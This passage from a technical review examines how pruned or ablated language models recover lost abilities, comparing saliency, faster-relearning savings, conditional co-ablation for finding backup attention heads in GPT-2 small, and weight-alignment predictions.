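(LoRA is a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices.)

Adding the lost components recovered 80% of the lost accuracy but reversed only 21% of the increase in perplexity. This may have improved test results without restoring most of what the model had lost. The training data probably matter too. Feng and colleagues trained on instructions and answers, whereas *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) retrained pruned models on ordinary text and found that general language modelling recovered better than the ability to retrieve facts to answer questions.

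The method also restores less of the old computation than its name suggests. Because c is the same for every input, it can correct a head's average output but cannot restore how that output used to vary from token to token. The directions taken from the intact model also don't limit what the method can learn. There are as many of them as there are numbers in the head's output, so they can be combined to produce any vector, even without b.

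Training b alone gave 57.13% accuracy, compared with 58.26% for the directions alone. Since both versions can represent the same vectors, the gap must come from how the training went. Randomly chosen heads still reached 57.57%, so the choice of heads mattered only moderately. A constant correction can therefore recover much of what pruning takes off test scores, but the heads may not have resumed their former roles.

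### Faster relearning as a test for traces

A damaged model may keep traces of an ability that no longer affect its answers. The training steps it saves, compared with a similar model that never had the ability, can reveal them:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps to learn for the first time)

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used this measure on speech recognition models. They trained models on German, then switched them to French until their German was barely better than guessing without the audio. When training switched back to German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so the advantage was not just a general benefit of having learned two languages. Swapping the earliest layers between the models reduced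 the advantage most, which suggests that the trace was mainly in those layers.

The choice of comparison model can greatly change the result. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any training signal on how to respond to check. When they later supplied that signal, the best-trained of these models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 8% counting a warm-up without the new signal. These models had a general knowledge of chess but no trace of earlier teaching on check, so anyone comparing them with an untrained model would have mistaken that general knowledge for such a trace.

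Marosi and Antal compared models that had never been taught the skill with models that had learned it and then lost it, matching the two groups on general ability and starting score. The untaught models needed 5 to 20 times as much data. Some models that had lost the skill through gradient ascent recovered much of it within 12 steps of training that gave no signal on responses to check, while models that had never learned it barely changed.

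Faster relearning shows that something useful survived, but not that the old mechanism returned. For example, a speech model could keep the features for German sounds in its early layers and build new mechanisms in all the later layers.

### Whether the original parts can still train

Frozen or permanently deleted parts cannot resume their roles, so any recovery has to rely on other parts of the model. Parts that can still be trained may resume their roles, but this is not guaranteed. In the OLMo-1B repair, the deleted weight was free to regrow, but the correction relied on many other weights instead.

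The type of damage may explain the difference. Corruption left GPT-2's heads connected and probably close to their old weights, so retraining could restore them with small changes. A deleted weight has no such advantage over the other weights in its row. An optimiser such as Adam tends to move all weights by similar amounts at each step, so it would spread the repair across the row.

This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and training data, and none varies only whether the damaged parts can train. A direct test would prune the same neurons from two copies of a model, keep them at zero in the first copy and let them regrow in the second, then retrain both on the same data. Pruning those neurons again would show whether the second copy had come to depend on them. The results of Lo and colleagues could have come from either condition.

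## Whether saliency predicts which components take over

An engineer who wants to keep a concept out of a model would like to predict which components might bring it back, so that those can be removed too. The idea that saliency could identify these components involves three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | When saliency is measured | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
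| Removing a salient neuron will do harm | Before the cut | Prune salient neurons, prune equally many random ones from the same layers, and compare the damage |
| A salient neuron will take over | Before the cut | Rank the surviving neurons by saliency and check whether the top ones become more important to the model |
| A salient neuron has taken over | After recovery | Cut the neuron from the recovered model and check whether the ability disappears |

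A saliency score can predict which components will take over only if it is measured before pruning, because a score measured after retraining describes where the concept is now. Lo and colleagues define "remapped" neurons as those that respond to the concept after pruning and retraining, so these neurons are salient by definition. Even if ablation confirmed their role, the score would identify them only after they had taken over.

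Their experiment also could not show whether the most salient neurons tend to take over, because it pruned the half with the highest saliency. If the pruned neurons stayed at zero, every neuron that took over came from the half that had responded least to place names. Saliency might still predict which neurons within that half took over, but testing this requires each remaining neuron's saliency score in the intact model and its causal role after retraining.

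### Whether removing salient neurons does harm

Evidence is mixed on whether removing salient neurons does more harm. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam, 2026) found that in language models specialised for mathematics and for code, pruning the neurons least selective for the model's task preserved accuracy better than random pruning. In DistilGPT2, however, pruning the neurons that responded most to place names did less damage than random pruning.

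The answer also depends on the test data. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the most influential neurons from a single MLP layer improved performance on data from other domains. Those neurons had been driving confident predictions that did not transfer.

Redundancy makes single importance scores even less reliable. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) describes tiny transformers, each with 16 attention heads and four MLPs, trained to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and then tested on longer lists. Ye ranked the 20 components by the size of the loss gradient for their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. In one of the ten sorting models, it was −0.18.

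Some heads in the sorting models had large gradients, although ablating one lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating all such heads in a model together lowered it by 43.8 points. The ten models had about 35 of these heads between them, so the individual drops add up to roughly 11 points per model, and the joint drop is about four times that. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio compares it with the average drop for a single head.

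The excess also doesn't prove that the components compensated for one another. Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 and each of three heads contributes 2 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all three reduces the lead by 6 and makes the answer wrong, even though no head responded to the loss of another. Whether or not the components compensated, the gradient ranking was misleading about single components and more accurate about the group.

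The choice of ablation also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families. In one of its studies, the results of zero ablation and resample ablation disagreed completely for the same neurons. The paper also found that different subsets could be sufficient for the same behavior.

### How a backup can look irrelevant

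Predicting which component will take over is harder than predicting harm, because the intact model may give no sign of it. Consider three units, A, B and N, that each output 1 on a place name and 0 on any other token. A later part of the network computes

score = 1 − φ(1 − A − B)

where φ sets negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. N does not affect the score.

| Units removed | Score on a place name |
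|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| N | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and N | 1 |

B is a backup for A, and N is irrelevant, but B and N have identical activations and so the same saliency. Ablating either one alone has no effect. Their gradients are both zero, since φ is flat at −1 and a small change in B makes no difference. Integrated gradients also gives zero, because with A present the score stays at 1 as B goes from 0 to 1.

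Gong and colleagues prove the general point with a similar construction. The model's logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where b is the backup's activation and w is a fixed change to the logits. The switch q is 1 while the primary set (the components that normally do the job) is present, and 0 once it is gone. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so the backup supplies the entire signal. A second unit, n, has the same activation as b but does not appear in the formula. The two units have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so any score computed from these three facts must rank them equally.

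This proof shows that such scores can fail, but not how often. Real backups are rarely completely dormant. For example, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small already had small effects in the intact model. The proof also covers only information about one unit at a time. Ablating A and B together would have revealed B's role, as would tracing the weights and finding that both units feed the same calculation.

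B outputs 1 whether or not A is present, so it is redundant rather than self-repairing. The freezing test, which holds a component at its original output, would not detect it. A method for finding backups therefore has to measure how much a unit matters after pruning, even if its output has not changed.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues do this with conditional co-ablation. The researcher chooses a primary set S, and the method scores every other component u as a possible backup:

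1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate u alone and record the logits z(u). The effect of u with S present is δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Ablate all of S and record the logits z(S).
4. Ablate S and u together and record z(S, u). The effect of u with S removed is δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S, u).
5. Convert both effects to sizes and subtract:

growth(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

The size of a list of logit changes v is

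E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over the prompts. Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore count most, and adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, since it would not alter the model's predictions.

In the example with A, B and N, suppose the score is the logit for "place" and the only other label has a logit of 0. The intact model then gives "place" a probability of 0.73. While A is present, B and N both have an effect of size 0. Once A is gone, ablating B lowers the logit by 1, an effect of size 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. B's growth is therefore about 0.20 and N's is 0.

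The subtraction removes importance that a component already had. A head that supplies essential information before and after the cut has a large effect both times, but its growth may be close to zero. The method needs no gradients or correct answers, and it can score 141 heads with 283 evaluations.

However, E squares the changes, so a component that does more harm after the cut can score as highly as one that does more good. A component with a high score is therefore only a candidate, and further tests have to establish what it does.

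### Finding the known backups

The main test used the three name movers in GPT-2 small as the primary set. The method ranked the remaining 141 heads, eight of which earlier research had identified as backup name movers. The test scored this ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

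Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, meaning it correctly ordered about 1,001 of the 1,064 (8 × 133) pairs of one backup head and one other head. The best intact-state score in the main comparison was AtP*, a refined form of attribution patching, at 0.665, or about 708 pairs.

A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have errors at the top when there are few backups to find. Only four of the eight known backups were in the top eight, and about six were in the top 20. The other four candidates in the top eight may include backups that earlier researchers missed, since freezing the top eight together reduced the lead of the right name by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups.

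The size of the advantage depends partly on the type of ablation. The main comparison used zero ablation. With mean ablation, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model reached 0.753, and conditional co-ablation reached 0.974.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Gong and colleagues got 0.758 when they ranked heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed. Using the difference between AtP* scores with and without the name movers gave 0.938, almost the same as conditional co-ablation.

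They also checked whether any comparable disruption would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how much removing them changed the model's outputs. Using these as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage removing them does.

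Researchers originally identified the eight backups by ablating the name movers, which gives an advantage to methods that do the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablating anything. They selected heads that attended to the right name and tended to copy names, and treated five that contributed little in the intact model as presumed backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, where it didn't have that advantage. Single ablation scored 0.444, but this is less informative, because heads chosen for contributing little to the answer are likely to score badly on a measure of importance in the intact model.

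### Intact-state scores that use the relation between heads

The known backups could be identified about as well with two other scores from the intact model as with conditional co-ablation. One was co-activation, which measures how closely the size of a head's output varies with that of the name movers across prompts. The other was how strongly a head attends to the correct name from the end of the prompt.

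| Score | ROC-AUC, all 141 heads | ROC-AUC, layers 9 to 11 only |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.909 |

These results do not contradict the proof, because neither measure uses only a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect. Co-activation compares each head with the heads to be removed, and the attention score requires knowing what those heads do.

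The last column shows that depth accounts for much of their success. All eight known backups are in layers 9 to 11, so any score that favors late layers does well when the list includes every head. Among late heads alone, conditional co-ablation loses little accuracy, while the other two scores fall below 0.8.

Co-activation is also less specific, since heads that are active together don't necessarily have the same function. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from each ranking, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. The right name's lead differed between the two removals by an average of 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for heads chosen by co-activation.

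### Weaker results beyond the name movers

Few circuits have a list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues also measured repair directly. They removed a set of heads, froze one surviving head at its output from the intact model, and recorded the additional drop in performance. They did this for four sets of heads in GPT-2 small, using three forms of prompt for each set, and compared the results with the ranking from conditional co-ablation.

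The average rank correlation was 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases, so the method does better than chance, but it still predicts poorly how much any given head repairs. The correlation was 0.20 for name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. It was 0.07 for heads that stop the model from copying the repeated name, and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens.

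The two measures may disagree partly because they track different things. Suppose a later head was suppressing the right answer and stops when the primary heads are removed. Freezing it would bring the suppression back, so its change counts as repair. But ablating it now has less effect than before, so its growth is negative. A redundant unit such as B has positive growth but no measured repair. Heads in layers before the removed ones cannot respond to the removal, so they all have zero repair, although their growth scores differ.

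Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads selected by the method being tested, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences. Averaged across model families, the damage was 6.70 times as large with heads selected by conditional co-ablation as with ten random heads, and 6.86 times as large with heads selected by AtP*, although AtP* used only the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B raised both averages considerably, with ratios above 22. The test does not isolate backups, since removing a head that was important from the start also adds to the damage.

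Some removed components may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, removed the circuits' connections and repeated the search. The second search found no strong compact backup circuit, but it could not rule out one spread over many more connections.

### Evidence from individual neurons

These accuracy figures are all for attention heads. Gong and colleagues also applied their method to groups of MLP hidden units in GPT-2 small, but only to check that the calculation works there. Shilov and colleagues provide a small equivalent for neurons by testing all 64 subsets of the six hidden units that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a word starting with a vowel after "an".

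The strongest of the six is in layer 14. While it is present, removing another unit, in layer 5, raises the divergence from the original predictions by at most about 0.01. Once the layer 14 unit is gone, the same removal raises it by almost 0.6. The layer 5 unit comes earlier in the network, so removing the layer 14 unit cannot have changed its output. That output was already useful, but the stronger unit made it redundant.

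Two weaker units together can also do better than the strongest one alone. Keeping only the unit in layer 5 and one in layer 12 gave a divergence of about 0.2, compared with 0.68 for the layer 14 unit alone. A ranking of single units would not show which combinations work.

These tests took place with almost all the other hidden units in the six layers removed. The growth in importance might be smaller in the full model, where other units could also compensate. Testing every subset is feasible only for small groups, since even 20 units have more than a million subsets.

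### Predicting links from the weights

Ahmad and colleagues found a clue to how components will respond without ablating anything or running the model on text. In their true-or-false task, each of the core hidden units that drove the verdict adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and each later unit reads the stream through its own weights. They computed the cosine similarity between the fixed vector and the later unit's reading weights, and expressed it relative to the values for 2,000 random readers in the same layer.

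This alignment predicted how strongly the later unit responded to the core. The rank correlation was 0.55 in Llama-3, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, with 16 to 23 directions tested in each model. Among ten heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation was also 0.82 for the weights that determine what a head attends to in other tokens. There was no clear relationship for the other two sets of weights tested.

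This is compatible with the proof that intact-state scores can fail, because the proof concerns scores that describe each unit on its own, while alignment describes a unit's relation to the component being removed. In the earlier two-unit self-repairing network, for instance, the weight connecting B to A would have revealed the link even while B was inactive.

Alignment cannot find every backup, though, because it only measures whether one component reads another's output. In the example with A, B and N, it would miss B, which never reads A's output and only feeds the same later calculation as A. It would also miss the layer 5 unit in Llama-3.1-8B, which cannot read the output of a unit in layer 14.

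A strong link also does not mean that a unit takes over. Alignment has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a unit that offsets the loss from one that passes it on. It predicts how much a unit responds, but not what the unit contributes afterward. Counterweights, for example, oppose the correct verdict less as the core's signal weakens, but start to support it only once the signal has changed enough. Alignment does not show how much change that takes.

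It is also unclear how much we can learn from alignment about the link in particular. Alignment correlated about as strongly with a unit's effect in the intact model (coefficients of 0.68 to 0.86), and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two with their data. They also selected units whose output weights were related to truth and falsity, so the correlation might be weaker among units in general.

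### What changes when the model can retrain

The experiments on GPT-2, Llama and the other pretrained models kept all weights fixed. Retraining can recruit components that could never act as backups in a frozen model. Return to unit N, which responds to place names but does not affect the score. Suppose an engineer prunes A and B, and training can adjust a weight v that connects N to the score. With v at 0 to begin with and a target score of 1, the error and its gradient are

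E = ½(1 − vN)²

∂E/∂v = −N(1 − vN)

N's activation on a place name is 1, so the gradient is −1 and the first training step begins to connect N to the score. For a unit whose activation on place names is 0, the gradient is 0, and v does not change until the unit has learned to respond to them.

Conditional co-ablation would correctly rank N at the bottom for a model with fixed weights. Saliency would rank N at the top, and N is the unit that training can use most easily. Saliency before pruning may therefore predict relearning better than it predicts self-repair. This expectation is only theoretical and may fail in a large network. Training also changes the weights that determine what each neuron responds to, and it could spread the lost function over many neurons that each respond weakly.

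Lo and colleagues did retrain their models, but they did not measure which neurons became more important. A direct test would prune the place-name neurons, hold them at zero and retrain. For each group u of surviving neurons, it would then compute

takeover(u) = damage from ablating u in the retrained model − damage from ablating u in the intact model

where damage is the loss of F1 on place names. Groups are preferable because the effects of single neurons are often too small to measure. If saliency predicts relearning, groups with high saliency in the intact model should have higher takeover scores than other groups of the same size in the same layer. Measuring conditional co-ablation scores just after the cut would show whether they predict relearning better than saliency does. The cut would have to be small enough to leave most of the model working.
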